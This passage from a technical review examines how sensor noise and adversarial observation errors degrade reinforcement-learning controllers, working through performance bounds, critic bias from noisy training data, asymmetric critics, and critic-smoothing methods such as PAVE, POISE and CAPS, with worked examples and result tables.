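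2LεC_m [p_s + γ/(1 − γ)].

With Lε = 0.01, C_m = 1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 2.00 if some action leads straight to an unsafe state and 1.98 if none does. Liu and colleagues take the p_s term as a reason to keep a distance from unsafe states. That is good advice, but p_s accounts for only 1% of the bound. The rest comes from assuming that a wrong action in any state, however far from danger, can lead to violations for the rest of the run.

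If every reading can be wrong, the expected cost of a policy that satisfies the limit κ under correct readings is at most

κ + 2LεC_m [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] [max p_s + γ/(1 − γ)].

With the same numbers, the bound adds at least 980 to κ, although the total cost cannot exceed 100. The last step of the proof doubles one term unnecessarily, but even without the doubling, the bound adds about 590. Liu and colleagues call the bound tight because the added cost goes to 0 when L or ε does. This is a weaker property than being attainable, and the shared-run argument limits the added cost to 50.3.

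For a cost critic like the one in Recovery RL, where the episode ends at the first violation, the total cost is at most 1. By the same argument, the discounted violation probability can increase by at most δ/(1 − γ(1 − δ)), or 0.50 in this test. A policy can come close to that limit if one wrong action is enough to cause a crash.

### What the bounds are good for

An engineer can rarely certify a controller with these bounds. To guarantee a loss of at most 1 out of 100, δ must be about 0.0001. If the policy draws its action from a Gaussian with a fixed standard deviation, the inequality that Zhang and colleagues use to estimate total variation then allows the mean action to shift by only 0.02% of that standard deviation.

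The change in the action distribution is the only quantity on the right-hand side of the bounds that depends on the policy, so Zhang and colleagues penalize it during training. But a small change does not make a policy good, since the coin flip has δ = 0 and earns half of what is possible.

More recent work keeps the same approach. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) defines the largest total variation change separately for each state, which makes it easier to recognise a policy that is sensitive in only a few states. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the policy under its optimal adversary as a separate "worst-case policy" and also bounds performance using total variation.

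Total variation fails for deterministic policies, which include the actors that TD3 trains. As Wu and colleagues note, the distance between two deterministic actions is 0 if they are identical and 1 otherwise, so the tiniest change in action counts as a complete one. For these policies they measure how far the action moves, and bound the loss by

[L_r + γR_max L_P/(1 − γ)]/(1 − γ) × the largest change in the action.

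Here L_P limits how fast the next-state distribution changes in total variation. With L_r, L_P and R_max all equal to 1 and γ = 0.99, an action change of 0.01 again gives a bound of 100. If the system is also deterministic, L_P is generally infinite and the bound is no longer finite.

A theorem by Maran and colleagues, restated with a proof in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses the Wasserstein distance between the action distributions. Applied to sensor error, its argument shows that the loss is at most L_Q/(1 − γ) times that distance, where L_Q is the steepest slope of the true Q with respect to the action. With γ = 0.99, if L_Q is 10 and the action moves by 0.01, the loss is at most 10 out of 100. This bound is usable and works for deterministic policies. However, the theorem guarantees a finite slope only if γL_P(1 + L_π)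 is below 1, which is a demanding condition, with L_P also measured by Wasserstein distance.

*CMR* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, bounds the loss over a run of H steps by a term of the order H L_r L_f^H × Mε, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the system's dynamics and M limits the slope of the policy. If L_f is 1.2, the factor H L_f^H reaches about 455,000 after 50 steps. The proof leaves out the policy's reaction to the growing gap between the runs with and without noise. Including it would raise the growth factor from L_f to L_f(1 + M). For systems in which errors grow, this bound is no tighter than the earlier ones.

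### Worst-case errors and partial observability

All these results concern policies that use only the current observation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* that a controller facing a fixed adversary ν is in a partially observable Markov decision process. The observation probabilities come from ν, and remembering past readings is generally useful. The state-adversarial problem is harder because one policy has to cope with every adversary the perturbation set allows.

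In one grid world example, a target is worth +1 and traps are worth −1, and an adversary can shift the observed position by one cell. The policy is a table rather than a neural network, so there is no approximation error, yet the worst adversary repeatedly sends the agent into a trap. A solver for partially observable problems then found a controller with eight memory states that almost cancels the adversary's effect. The solver was given that adversary in advance, however, so an adversary that adapts to the new controller might still defeat it.

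The sensor bias in the opening example shows how memory helps. The first reading is 4.70 and the action is −0.94, so a controller that assumes the reading is correct predicts that the next one will be 1.2 × 4.70 − 0.94 = 4.70. The sensor returns 4.74. In this system a constant bias produces a discrepancy one-fifth of its size, so the controller can infer from the 0.04 difference that the readings are 0.2 too low and correct them. The method requires an accurate model, and a gust of wind that pushes x by 0.04 would produce the same discrepancy.

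An adversary could avoid detection by making the false readings follow the system's dynamics, but the error would then have to grow by 20% per step. Starting from 0.01, it would exceed a limit of 0.2 after 17 steps. A bounded sensor error therefore cannot sustain a false trajectory indefinitely in a system whose nearby states move apart.

Learned memory is less dependable. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary networks with recurrent ones, which carry information from step to step, on four simulated robots. After standard training, the recurrent network's average reward under the strongest attack was −513 on the four-legged robot, compared with −872 for the ordinary network. On the running cheetah, the recurrent network did worse, averaging −886 compared with −660. When they trained each policy in alternation with a learned adversary, the recurrent network had the higher average on all four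 robots, including 3,219 compared with 2,213 on a walker. Rewards varied widely between episodes, so some of the smaller gains may be due to chance.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) studies a case between fixed noise and an unrestricted adversary, in which the adversary can choose any observation probabilities within a distance δ of a nominal set. A larger δ only adds options for the adversary, so the worst-case value cannot improve as δ grows. An engineer who needs a certain minimum value can therefore find the largest tolerable δ by repeatedly halving an interval, and ten halvings locate it to within a thousandth of the initial range.

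## How noisy training data distort the critic

Sensor noise during training, unlike noise that reaches an already fixed policy, enters the critic's training data and changes what it learns. Regression averages values over the states that could have produced a reading, choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours overestimates, and bootstrapping (computing targets from the critic's own estimates) spreads both errors to other states.

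### Averaging over possible states

Suppose a machine's value is −100 at positions below x = 0 and 0 at positions above. All positions are equally likely before the sensor reading, and the sensor adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. Of the training records with a reading of 0.1, about 16% come from positions below 0 and have a target of −100. The other 84% have a target of 0. The critic receives the same input in all these records, so it can return only one number, c. The mean squared error, 0.16(c + 100)² + 0.84c², is smallest at c = −16.

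In general, regression on noisy inputs converges to E[V(s) | o], the average value of the possible states, each weighted by its probability given the reading. This average depends on the sensor:

| Sensor standard deviation | Correct average at a reading of 0.1 | at a reading of −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2.3 | −97.7 |
| 0.1 | −15.9 | −84.1 |
| 0.2 | −30.9 | −69.1 |

A critic trained on sensor noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives correct values for that noise level. If the sensor degrades and the standard deviation rises to 0.2, the critic's estimate of −16 at a reading of 0.1 is too optimistic, because the correct average is now −31. If the sensor improves, the estimate is too pessimistic. For readings on the other side of the boundary, the errors are reversed.

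The averaging also smooths the critic. The true value jumps at 0, but the critic's slope never exceeds about 400 when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, or about 200 when it is 0.2. Random gusts would smooth the true value as well, but sensor noise smooths only the estimate and leaves the actual boundary as sharp as before.

The average also depends on how often each state appears in the training data. If positions above 0 are nine times as common as positions below 0, the correct average at a reading of 0.1 rises from −16 to −2. A policy that learns to avoid the dangerous side produces this kind of data. If wind later pushes the machine toward that side more often, the critic's estimate is too optimistic even though the sensor has not changed.

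### Overestimation from the maximum

Suppose two actions both have a true value of 0, and the critic's estimates of them have independent Gaussian errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the larger of the two averages 0.56. With ten such actions, the largest estimate averages 1.54. A DQN uses this maximum in its targets, which biases them upward. In TD3 and SAC, the actor shifts toward actions the critic rates highly, including those rated highly only because of estimation errors, even though neither algorithm computes a maximum over all actions.

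Input noise makes this worse by scattering the targets. In the position example, the targets at a reading of 0.1 are either −100 or 0, with a standard deviation of 37, even though the value at each position is fixed. The average of 100 such records has a standard deviation of 3.7. If two actions have the same value and the critic learns each from 100 separate records, the larger estimate is too high by 2.1 on average. More data shrinks this error but does not stop the critic from averaging over possible states.

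TD3 and SAC counter this by using the lower of two critics' estimates. The lower of two independent errors of size 1 has a mean of −0.56. Using the lower estimate does not undo the averaging, because both critics learn from the same noisy readings and converge to −16.

### Errors that bootstrapping copies

The target r + γQ̂(o′, a′) contains the critic's own estimate for the next step, so an error e in that estimate enters the target as γe and the target one step earlier as γ²e. With γ = 0.99, an error of 10 still contributes about 6 to the estimate fifty steps earlier. Errors in the same direction add up. If taking the maximum over actions adds 0.56 at every step, the total overestimate Δ satisfies Δ = γ(Δ + 0.56), which gives about 55.

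Bootstrapping can also erase information that the readings contain. Suppose half of all machines have a permanent hidden fault that gives a reward of −1 at every step. For γ = 0.99, the value is −100 with the fault and 0 without it. At each step, a sensor reports whether the fault is present and is right 90% of the time, with errors independent across steps. The average value is then −90 after a "fault" reading and −10 after "no fault". A critic trained on the returns of complete runs learns these averages.

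A bootstrapped critic that receives only the latest reading does not. After a "fault" reading, the next reading is "fault" again with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The critic's estimates F (for "fault") and N (for "no fault") therefore settle where

F = −0.9 + 0.99(0.82F + 0.18N)

N = −0.1 + 0.99(0.18F + 0.82N).

The solution is F = −51 and N = −49. The two estimates are almost equal because each target uses only the next reading and leaves out the evidence from the current one. This happens even without a maximum and with unlimited data for the critic.

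Kobayashi (2026), in *Pseudo-Quantized Actor-Critic Algorithm for Robustness to Noisy Temporal Difference Error*, reviews the usual ways to steady bootstrapped targets. Slowly updated target networks reduce fluctuations but slow learning. Averaging or otherwise combining several critics lets their errors offset each other but takes more memory and computation. Neither method helps in the fault example, because learning settles at −51 and −49 even without fluctuations. The critic needs either a memory of past readings or the true state.

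### Experiments with noisy observations and actions

In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) trained SAC on three simulated robots with Gaussian noise on either the observations or the actions. Each run lasted one million steps, with five random seeds per setting. Even mild observation noise strongly lowered returns for a running quadruped and a walking humanoid. Action noise noticeably lowered returns only at higher levels, but the two noise scales are not comparable because action noise passes through the robot's dynamics before it affects the next observation.

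For the quadruped, observation noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 made the largest Q-values in the training batches diverge, and training did not recover. Bordne and Biedenkapp attribute the divergence to unstable bootstrapped updates. Averaging over possible states cannot cause it, since an average never exceeds the largest value in it. The humanoid's Q-values showed no comparable overestimation at the same noise level, although its returns also fell. An engineer who watches only for diverging Q-values would therefore miss some failures.

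The study also measured plasticity, a network's ability to fit new targets. The researchers created these targets by adding random offsets to the critic's current outputs, then recorded what fraction of the resulting error a fixed number of training steps could remove. For the quadruped, most runs that did no better than a random policy had suffered a catastrophic loss of plasticity, and such losses were more common with more noise. In the easiest task, making a walker run, noise instead helped the critics stay plastic.

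Resetting all networks every 200,000 steps improved the combined score over plain SAC, and the advantage grew with observation noise. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, mainly prevented the Q-values from diverging. Resets alone did better than resets with layer normalisation at all three levels of observation noise. But for the humanoid at a deviation of 0.05, plain SAC and all three modified versions reached similar returns.

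The averaging argument suggests that a critic should be trained with the noise it will receive at deployment. Bordne and Biedenkapp cite contrary evidence from a 2022 cart-pole study by Glossop and colleagues, in which controllers trained with observation noise did worse at every test noise level than controllers trained without it. This result is compatible with the argument, because the average describes what the critic should converge to, and noise can prevent it from converging. Resets help, which supports this explanation because they change only the learning process. Bordne and Biedenkapp did not test whether the trained controllers were safe.

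### Noise on rewards and targets

Kobayashi's experiments disturbed the learning signal and left the observations clean. His method, PQAC, passes the temporal-difference error (the gap between the target and the critic's estimate) through S-shaped functions that flatten out, so very large errors have little effect on the networks. He tested it on a running cheetah and on an arm that pushes an object, with 28 random seeds per method and 100 test episodes per trained policy. In separate runs, he replaced the group of value networks with a single one, made the target network follow the main network more quickly, or added Gaussian noise to a time-averaged reward.

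PQAC remained robust on both tasks. An ordinary actor-critic lost much of its performance on the cheetah task and was among the weaker methods on the pushing task. A variant of SAC was the most robust method overall on the cheetah task but extremely fragile on the pushing task. In a further test, the reward measured how closely the actions matched those sampled from an expert policy. PQAC beat the ordinary actor-critic on both tasks in that test, but a poorly trained expert lowered both methods' results by about the same amount.

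Suppressing large errors is risky for a safety-critical critic, because a large error may come from a real crash. In the position example, the 16% of targets at −100 make the correct estimate −16, even though they look like outliers. Kobayashi lists the smooth L1 loss, which grows quadratically for small errors and linearly for large ones, as a common simple remedy for noisy targets. With the usual threshold of 1, the critic in the example would learn −0.19, which hides almost all of the danger. A designer can avoid this by scaling the failure penalty to 1. No error then exceeds the threshold, so the critic learns the average target, as it would with squared error.

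### Filtering before the critic

A filter combines several sensor readings into a better estimate of the state, which the critic then receives as input. If the machine stands still, averaging four independent readings reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.2 to 0.1. The correct value at an estimate of 0.1 is then −16 instead of −31. The critic should train on the filter's output because the correct average depends on the errors that remain after filtering.

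*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a learned filter called CaDiff and combines it with SAC. A recurrent network estimates the state from the observations, and a diffusion model then removes noise from the estimate in small steps. An extra training objective favors estimates that predict the same rewards and next states as the original observations. The researchers added Gaussian noise to observations and rewards in six simulated tasks, each of which also hid either velocities or positions.

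CaDiff's returns were at least 14% higher than plain SAC's and at least 29% higher than those of an earlier diffusion filter. When the researchers switched off parts of the method, they found that removing noise from observations helped much more in most tasks than removing it from rewards. They attribute this to observations containing more values than rewards. The table shows the return at three noise scales, each with the best of three filter settings.

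| Task | Noise scale 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocities hidden | 791 | 789 | 648 |
| Ant, positions hidden | 574 | 615 | 538 |
| Hopper, velocities hidden | 214 | 24 | 26 |
| Hopper, positions hidden | 183 | 50 | 49 |
| Walker, velocities hidden | 285 | 34 | 36 |
| Walker, positions hidden | 65 | 65 | 62 |

Li and colleagues describe performance as stable at high noise because they see no significant change between noise scales 0.5 and 1, but in three of the six tasks most of the return was already lost at 0.5. Their theoretical bound on the value error does not help here, because at γ = 0.99 it multiplies the error in the learned measure of similarity between states by more than 10,000, while values can be at most 100. The method also takes about 215 milliseconds per training update, compared with 25 for SAC. Some of the extra computation remains at deployment because the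 policy acts on the filtered state.

Filtering first makes the most sense when successive readings have independent errors and the engineer has a good model of the machine's motion. Training directly on noisy readings is simpler and can be enough if the deployed sensor has the same noise and a single reading is informative. In the fault example, direct training fails even with matching noise, because one reading gives a bootstrapped critic too little information.

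### Giving the critic the true state

In asymmetric training, only the critic receives the true state, so in the fault example it learns the separate values −100 and 0. The machine is faulty in 90% of the records with a "fault" reading, so the actor's updates on that reading weight the two cases correctly. The averaging now happens in the actor's updates instead of in the critic, and the noise in training should still match that of the deployed sensor.

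Researchers give different explanations for why the true state helps the critic. Lambrechts and colleagues attribute the benefit to the error terms that the state removes. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, argue that the history of observations and actions already contains everything needed to train the policy. They conjecture that the state helps because it is a ready-made feature, so the critic doesn't have to learn a good summary of the history. Baisero and Amato's argument assumes a complete history, but a real network may keep only a poor summary of it, so both explanations can hold.

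Baisero and Amato also prove that the value of the true state, V(s), is in general a biased estimate of the value given the history. Suppose a car is 2 metres from a wall and its sensor reads 2 or 3 metres with equal probability. The actor brakes if the reading is 2, for an expected return of 0, and coasts if it is 3, for an expected return of −100. V(s) is the average of the two, −50, which differs from the expected return after either reading.

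A critic that also receives the action, as in TD3 and SAC, gives the right value in both cases if the actor has no memory and the sensor errors are independent from step to step. The state and action together then determine the expected return, so Q(s, a) averages to the correct value for each reading. The bias returns if the actor remembers past readings or if the sensor errors persist. The simulator can remove it by giving the critic the missing information, such as the actor's memory or the sensor's current bias.

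This bias can be severe when the task requires memory. Baisero and Amato compared critics on eight navigation tasks in which the agent had to gather and remember information, with 20 runs per method. A critic given only the true state was competitive in one task, failed completely in four, settled on poor behaviour in two and became unstable in one. A critic given both the state and the history was among the best in all eight, and in two of them no other critic led to a solution. Baisero and Amato still expect a state-only critic to help when the observations are nearly complete.

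The drone chase by Louette and colleagues fits this expectation, though it tested hidden targets rather than noisy readings. In the arena without the wall, the state-only critic did about as well over 20 seeds as the critic that also had the actor's memory. In the arena with the wall, the pursuer hit the wall in roughly 35 to 40% of episodes with every critic that learned the task, so a better critic input did not make the flying much safer.

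*Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) shows that the critic can use any extra signal that depends on the state, instead of the complete state, without biasing the actor's updates, and that well-chosen signals can work as well as the full state or better. *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?* (2026) applies the same principle to delayed readings by giving the critic hindsight and leaving the actor's delayed input unchanged. Removing the bias does not guarantee fast learning, however. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, the basic method can need more samples than any polynomial in the size of the problem, even if the critic has both the state and the history.

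A critic trained on true states is also unsuitable for raw sensor readings at deployment. In the position example, it returns 0 for an input of 0.1 because a machine that is actually at 0.1 is safe. If 0.1 is instead a reading from a sensor with a deviation of 0.1, the correct estimate is −16. An engineer who needs a critic at run time can train a separate one on sensor readings or average the original critic's output over the possible true states.

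## How the critic's shape carries sensor noise into the action

The actor is trained to output the action with the highest critic value in each state. If that action differs sharply between neighbouring states, a small sensor error at deployment can cause a large error in the motor command.

### How far the preferred action moves

Let a*(s) be the action with the highest estimate Q̂(s, a) in state s, and take a single state variable and a single action first. The action gradient g(s, a) is the slope of Q̂ in the action. At the peak this slope is zero, so g(s, a*(s)) = 0. The condition holds in every state, so its derivative with respect to s is also zero:

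∂g/∂s + (∂g/∂a)(da*/ds) = 0, which gives da*/ds = (∂g/∂s) / (−∂g/∂a).

The numerator is the mixed derivative, which measures how fast the action gradient changes with the state. The denominator is the curvature of Q̂ with respect to the action. A change of state tilts the curve of Q̂ plotted against the action, and the same tilt moves a flat peak farther than a sharp one.

With several states and actions, both quantities become matrices. Lee and colleagues prove that if the mixed derivative has a norm of at most M and the curvature is at least μ in every action direction, then

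‖a*(s) − a*(s′)‖ ≤ (M/μ) ‖s − s′‖.

With M = 10 and μ = 2, a sensor error of 0.1 moves the preferred action by at most 0.5.

This bound does not depend on how large the critic's estimate is. Adding any function of the state alone to Q̂ does not change the preferred action, even if that function is very steep. Dividing the critic by three also leaves the bound unchanged, because M and μ shrink by the same factor. A small Lipschitz constant for the critic is therefore no evidence that the actor tolerates noise.

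The bound covers only a peak that moves continuously. Take Q̂ = −(a² − 1)² + 0.1sa, which has two peaks for small s, near a = −1 and a = 1. The curvature at the higher peak is at least 8 and the mixed derivative is 0.1, so M/μ is only 0.0125. But as s goes from negative to positive, the higher peak switches from the one near −1 to the one near 1, and the preferred action jumps by 2. A practical example is a car that can pass an obstacle on either side. Because an actor network is continuous, for some states in between it steers near the middle, toward the obstacle. Lee and colleagues note that their derivation fails where the best action is not unique or lies at the limit of the permitted range.

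### A worked example

Consider x′ = 1.2x + u again, this time with no limit on u and no failure state. Each step costs x² + u², there is no discounting, and the reward is the cost with its sign reversed. The optimal value has the form V(x) = −Px², so the value of an action is

Q(x, u) = −[x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)²].

Setting the slope of Q in u to zero gives u = −1.2P/(1 + P) · x. Substituting this action into Q gives P = 1 + 1.44P/(1 + P), whose positive solution is P = 1.952. The action curvature is 2(1 + P) = 5.90, and the mixed derivative has magnitude 2 × 1.2 × P = 4.69. Their ratio is 0.794, so the best policy is u = −0.794x, and the system under it becomes x′ = 0.406x.

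If the sensor adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the action is off by 0.079 on a typical step. An action error e lowers Q by half the curvature times e², so the noise adds an average penalty of 2.95 × 0.079², or about 0.019 per step. Without noise, the controller would settle at x = 0 and incur no penalty.

Suppose next that a learned critic has the correct mixed derivative but only a third of the correct curvature. The gain rises to 2.38 and the system becomes x′ = −1.18x. Each step now overshoots zero and lands 18% farther away on the other side, so the machine is unstable even with a perfect sensor. The table shows the results for other curvatures. The third column gives the factor that multiplies the state at every step, and the state diverges when the magnitude of this factor exceeds 1. The fourth column gives the corresponding growth when every reading arrives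 one step late.

| Critic's curvature relative to the correct one | Gain | Factor per step | Factor with late readings | Noise cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.019 |
| 3/4 | 1.06 | 0.14 | 1.03 | 0.035 |
| 1/2 | 1.59 | −0.39 | 1.26 | 0.129 |
| 1/3 | 2.38 | −1.18 | 1.54 | no limit |

Halving the critic's curvature doubles the gain, and the noise then degrades performance about seven times as much. If readings arrive one step late, even a critic with three-quarters of the correct curvature gives an unstable controller, although the same critic gives a stable one when readings arrive on time.

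A critic can easily learn the wrong curvature. If the controller explores with action noise of standard deviation 0.1, the value of its actions varies by only about 0.03 around the peak, while the value of the state x = 1 is −1.95. An error that is small compared with the state's value can therefore hide the curvature. A flat peak also magnifies errors in the critic's action gradient, because an error e moves the peak by e divided by the curvature.

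Training on noisy readings, by contrast, reduces the magnitude of the mixed derivative. If the state x and the sensor error are Gaussian with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.1, the average state given a reading o is 0.8o. The averaged critic then has a mixed derivative of magnitude 3.75. Its curvature is still 5.90, so the gain falls to 0.635.

### Ordinary critics rarely have a clean peak

Lee and colleagues tested how often trained TD3 critics meet the conditions of the bound on six simulated tasks: a lunar lander, a pendulum, a reaching arm, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot called Ant. Unregularised critics curved downward in every action direction in 100% of the visited states on the arm task, but in only 14 to 47% on the other five. In the remaining states, the action was not near a proper peak, so the formula for its sensitivity does not apply.

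The critics also became more irregular as training went on. On the lander, the largest mixed derivative grew from 273 after 100,000 steps to 1,105 after 500,000.

The formula also doesn't hold for actions at the limit of their range, because a small sensor error has no effect on an action that stays at its limit. The action changes only when the error is large enough to bring the critic's peak back inside the range. *POISE* (2026), a follow-up study with the same six tasks, found that on four of them, 24 to 32% of ordinary TD3 controllers' actions were close to their limits, although Lee and colleagues expect actions at the limit to be rare.

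### PAVE: three penalties on the critic

Lee and colleagues turned the bound into a training method, Policy-Aware Value-field Equalization (PAVE). It adds three penalties to the critic's regression loss and leaves the actor's updates unchanged:

- The first penalty adds slight Gaussian noise to a recorded state and measures the squared change in the action gradient. Reducing it lowers M in all directions.
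- The second compares the action gradients at two consecutive states of a recorded run, with the action held fixed. It lowers the mixed derivative along the directions in which the machine actually moves.
- The third measures the curvature along a random action direction and penalises any shortfall below a fixed margin. Without it, a critic could satisfy the other two by becoming flat.

The study measures the effect on the controller with an oscillation score introduced in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020). The score adds up the amplitudes of the frequencies in the action sequence, giving more weight to higher frequencies. A constant action scores 0.

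PAVE raised the share of states with a proper peak to between 64% and 100%, and lowered the largest mixed derivative on five of the six tasks. With TD3, it had the lowest oscillation score on all six tasks in a comparison with three methods that smooth the actor. On the hopper, the score fell from 2.72 to 0.95. With SAC, PAVE had the lowest score on only two tasks. SAC's controllers oscillate less than TD3's on most of the tasks even without PAVE.

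The evidence that the curvature penalty is necessary is mixed. In one experiment on the walker, the first two penalties alone raised the oscillation score from 1.83 to 2.10, and adding the curvature penalty lowered it to 1.48. Lee and colleagues take this to confirm that a smaller M does not help if μ vanishes. In their other experiment on the same task, run on different hardware, the first two penalties alone lowered the score from 1.99 to 1.50.

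### POISE: pricing the movement of the peak

PAVE penalises a change in the action gradient equally in every direction, but how far that change moves the preferred action depends on the curvature in that direction. A gradient change of 1 moves the preferred action by 0.1 where the curvature is 10 and by 2 where it is 0.5. On the walker, the largest curvature of an ordinary critic was typically 27 times the smallest, so the same gradient change could move the preferred action 27 times as far in one direction as in another.

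The POISE method combines both factors into one penalty. Suppose the machine moves from s to s′ but keeps the action a that was best in s. The action gradient at a was zero and is now Δg. With curvature B, the new peak lies about Δg/B away. The estimate falls from the peak by half the curvature times the squared distance, so the value lost by holding the old action is

½ B (Δg/B)² = ½ (Δg)²/B.

With several actions, B is a matrix and the loss is ½ ΔgᵀB⁻¹Δg. The approximation is accurate for small changes of state, provided the critic has a proper peak and the best action does not jump to a different peak.

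The same expression gives the cost of a sensor error, because a controller that misreads the state applies the best action for a different state. In the worked example, an error of 0.1 gives Δg = 0.469, and ½ × 0.469²/5.90 is again 0.019. But the expression uses the critic's curvature, so for the critic with a third of the correct curvature it gives 0.056, although the true cost is unbounded.

During training, POISE computes this quantity for two changes of state. One is the step the machine took, and the other has the same size in each coordinate but random signs, so the penalty also covers states beside the recorded path. Real critics often curve upward in some direction, which would make the penalty negative, so POISE uses the absolute curvature, with a floor at a tenth of its average. It also multiplies the penalty by the average curvature so that the penalty scales with the rewards as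 the regression loss does.

The penalty can fall because the gradient changes less or because the curvature grows. To separate the two, the researchers blocked the updates that act through the curvature. The oscillation scores then stayed near those of plain TD3 on all three tasks tested. On the hopper, for instance, the score was 3.05, compared with 2.65 for plain TD3. This is better evidence for the role of curvature than the conflicting PAVE experiments.

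### Results on simulated robots

*POISE* retrained all the methods under the same conditions with five random seeds each. The table shows the TD3 results. CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP smooth the actor directly. The second column gives the factor by which each method reduced the oscillation score, averaged over the six tasks.

| Method | Reduction in oscillation score | Return, hopper | Return, walker | Time per training update |
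|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | – | 3,595 | 4,596 | 1 |
| CAPS | 1.9 | 2,822 | 5,259 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Grad-CAPS | 1.6 | 3,164 | 5,049 | 1.2–1.4 |
| ASAP | 1.1 | 2,685 | 4,834 | 1.5–1.7 |
| PAVE | 2.2 | 2,840 | 5,501 | 3.6–3.8 |
| POISE | 5.9 | 3,208 | 4,503 | 2.9–5.7 |

POISE had the lowest score on every task except the reaching arm, where plain TD3 was already smooth. The average reduction is high largely because the score fell by a factor of 14 on the lander; the geometric mean is 4.5. The return fell by 11% on the hopper and rose by 14% on Ant. With SAC, the score fell by an average factor of 2.3 for POISE and 1.3 for PAVE.

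The comparison favours POISE in one respect: the researchers chose its penalty weight for each task on the same seeds they reported, while the other methods kept their published settings. They also ran POISE with a single weight rule fixed in advance on other seeds. This version smoothed slightly more, by a factor of 6.2, but the hopper's return was 26% below plain TD3's. On five new seeds, POISE with its original weights again oscillated least on the same five tasks, and the hopper's return was higher than plain TD3's, at 3,504 compared with 2,692. The effect on return is therefore much less certain than the effect on smoothness.

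### Tests with unseen noise and delay

None of these controllers had trained with sensor noise. For the noise test, the researchers shifted each reading by a random amount of up to σ times that reading's normal standard deviation. In a separate test, every observation arrived one step late. The table gives the return at the lowest and highest noise levels and how much the delay changed the return.

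| Method | Lander, σ = 0.01 / 0.1 | Hopper, σ = 0.01 / 0.1 | Walker, σ = 0.01 / 0.1 | Hopper with delay | Walker with delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain TD3 | 208 / 170 | 3,596 / 3,515 | 4,594 / 4,530 | −42% | −19% |
| CAPS | 244 / 208 | 2,731 / 2,565 | 5,183 / 5,248 | −43% | −11% |
| PAVE | 257 / 184 | 2,847 / 2,412 | 5,507 / 5,496 | −31% | −16% |
| POISE | 226 / 219 | 3,206 / 3,121 | 4,489 / 4,519 | +2% | −24% |

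On the lander, POISE lost 3% of its return between the two noise levels, while plain TD3 lost 18%. On the hopper and the walker, plain TD3 lost almost nothing, and on the hopper it kept the highest return of all the methods. In Lee and colleagues' own test, plain TD3 lost only about 3% on the walker, which weakens their interpretation of PAVE's steady return there as a sign that it separates input errors from actions. The noise may have been too weak to affect the return, since even at σ = 0.1 its standard deviation was only about 6% of the normal variation in the readings.

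The oscillation scores show more clearly how much noise reached the motors. POISE had the lowest score at every noise level on all three tasks. PAVE's score on the lander rose from 0.64 to 2.16, close to plain TD3's 2.72, so a controller that is smooth with clean readings can still react strongly to noisy ones.

With delay, POISE was the only method whose return on the hopper did not fall, but on the walker it lost more than plain TD3 did. When the researchers held each action for four steps, as a slow control computer might, POISE lost 42% of its return on the hopper and 34% on the walker, while every other method lost at least 81%.

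### From the preferred action to the executed one

The theory describes the critic's preferred action, but the machine executes the actor's output, which can be far from it. Actions on these tasks range from −1 to 1 in each dimension. On the walker, the plain TD3 actor's output was on average 1.25 away from the nearest peak found by a search on the critic. With POISE, the distance was 0.14.

The predicted movement of the peak is therefore a poor guide to how an ordinary controller behaves. Across 150 critics trained without POISE, its rank correlation with the actual change in action averaged 0.60. The change in gradient alone, which ignores curvature, did slightly better at 0.64. For critics trained with POISE, the predicted peak movement, which includes curvature, was the better predictor on three tasks, equally good on two and worse on Ant.

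An engineer therefore can't determine how strongly a controller reacts to noise by measuring M/μ on its existing critic. Perturbing the actor's input and recording the change in its output tests this directly. The bound is more useful as a guide to training, because a critic with a single clear peak gives the actor a definite action to aim for.

### Smoothing the actor directly

The older approach leaves the critic alone and penalises the actor. Mysore and colleagues introduced Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), which subtracts two terms from the actor's objective:

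λ_T ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖ + λ_S ‖π(s) − π(s̄)‖.

Here s′ is the next state in a recorded run, and s̄ is s with added Gaussian noise, whose size the designer matches to the expected sensor error. The first term, weighted by λ_T, discourages abrupt changes over time, and the second, weighted by λ_S, discourages reactions to noise.

Mysore and colleagues first tried CAPS on a tracking task with no noise and no complicated dynamics, in which the ideal action equals the observed distance to the goal. Without CAPS, TD3 learned a policy that nearly always chose one of two extreme actions, which made it oscillate around the goal. Training can therefore produce a jittery controller even without sensor noise. With CAPS, the learned policy came close to the ideal straight line.

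A small quadrotor used almost 80% less power with a CAPS controller than with an earlier learned controller, whose rapid motor commands could overheat the motors. The CAPS controller was also trained with a simpler reward, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing. However, the researchers report that the simple reward had previously failed to produce safe controllers. PAVE and POISE have no comparable hardware test.

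Too strong a penalty stops the controller from reacting at all. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, trained controllers with noisy observations on four simulated tasks, using 18 seeds and the settings from the published CAPS code. On a four-legged robot, CAPS reduced the average change in action per step from 0.635 without smoothing to 0.002, and the return fell from 2,724 to 911. Kobayashi notes that better settings might avoid this but would have to be found for each task.

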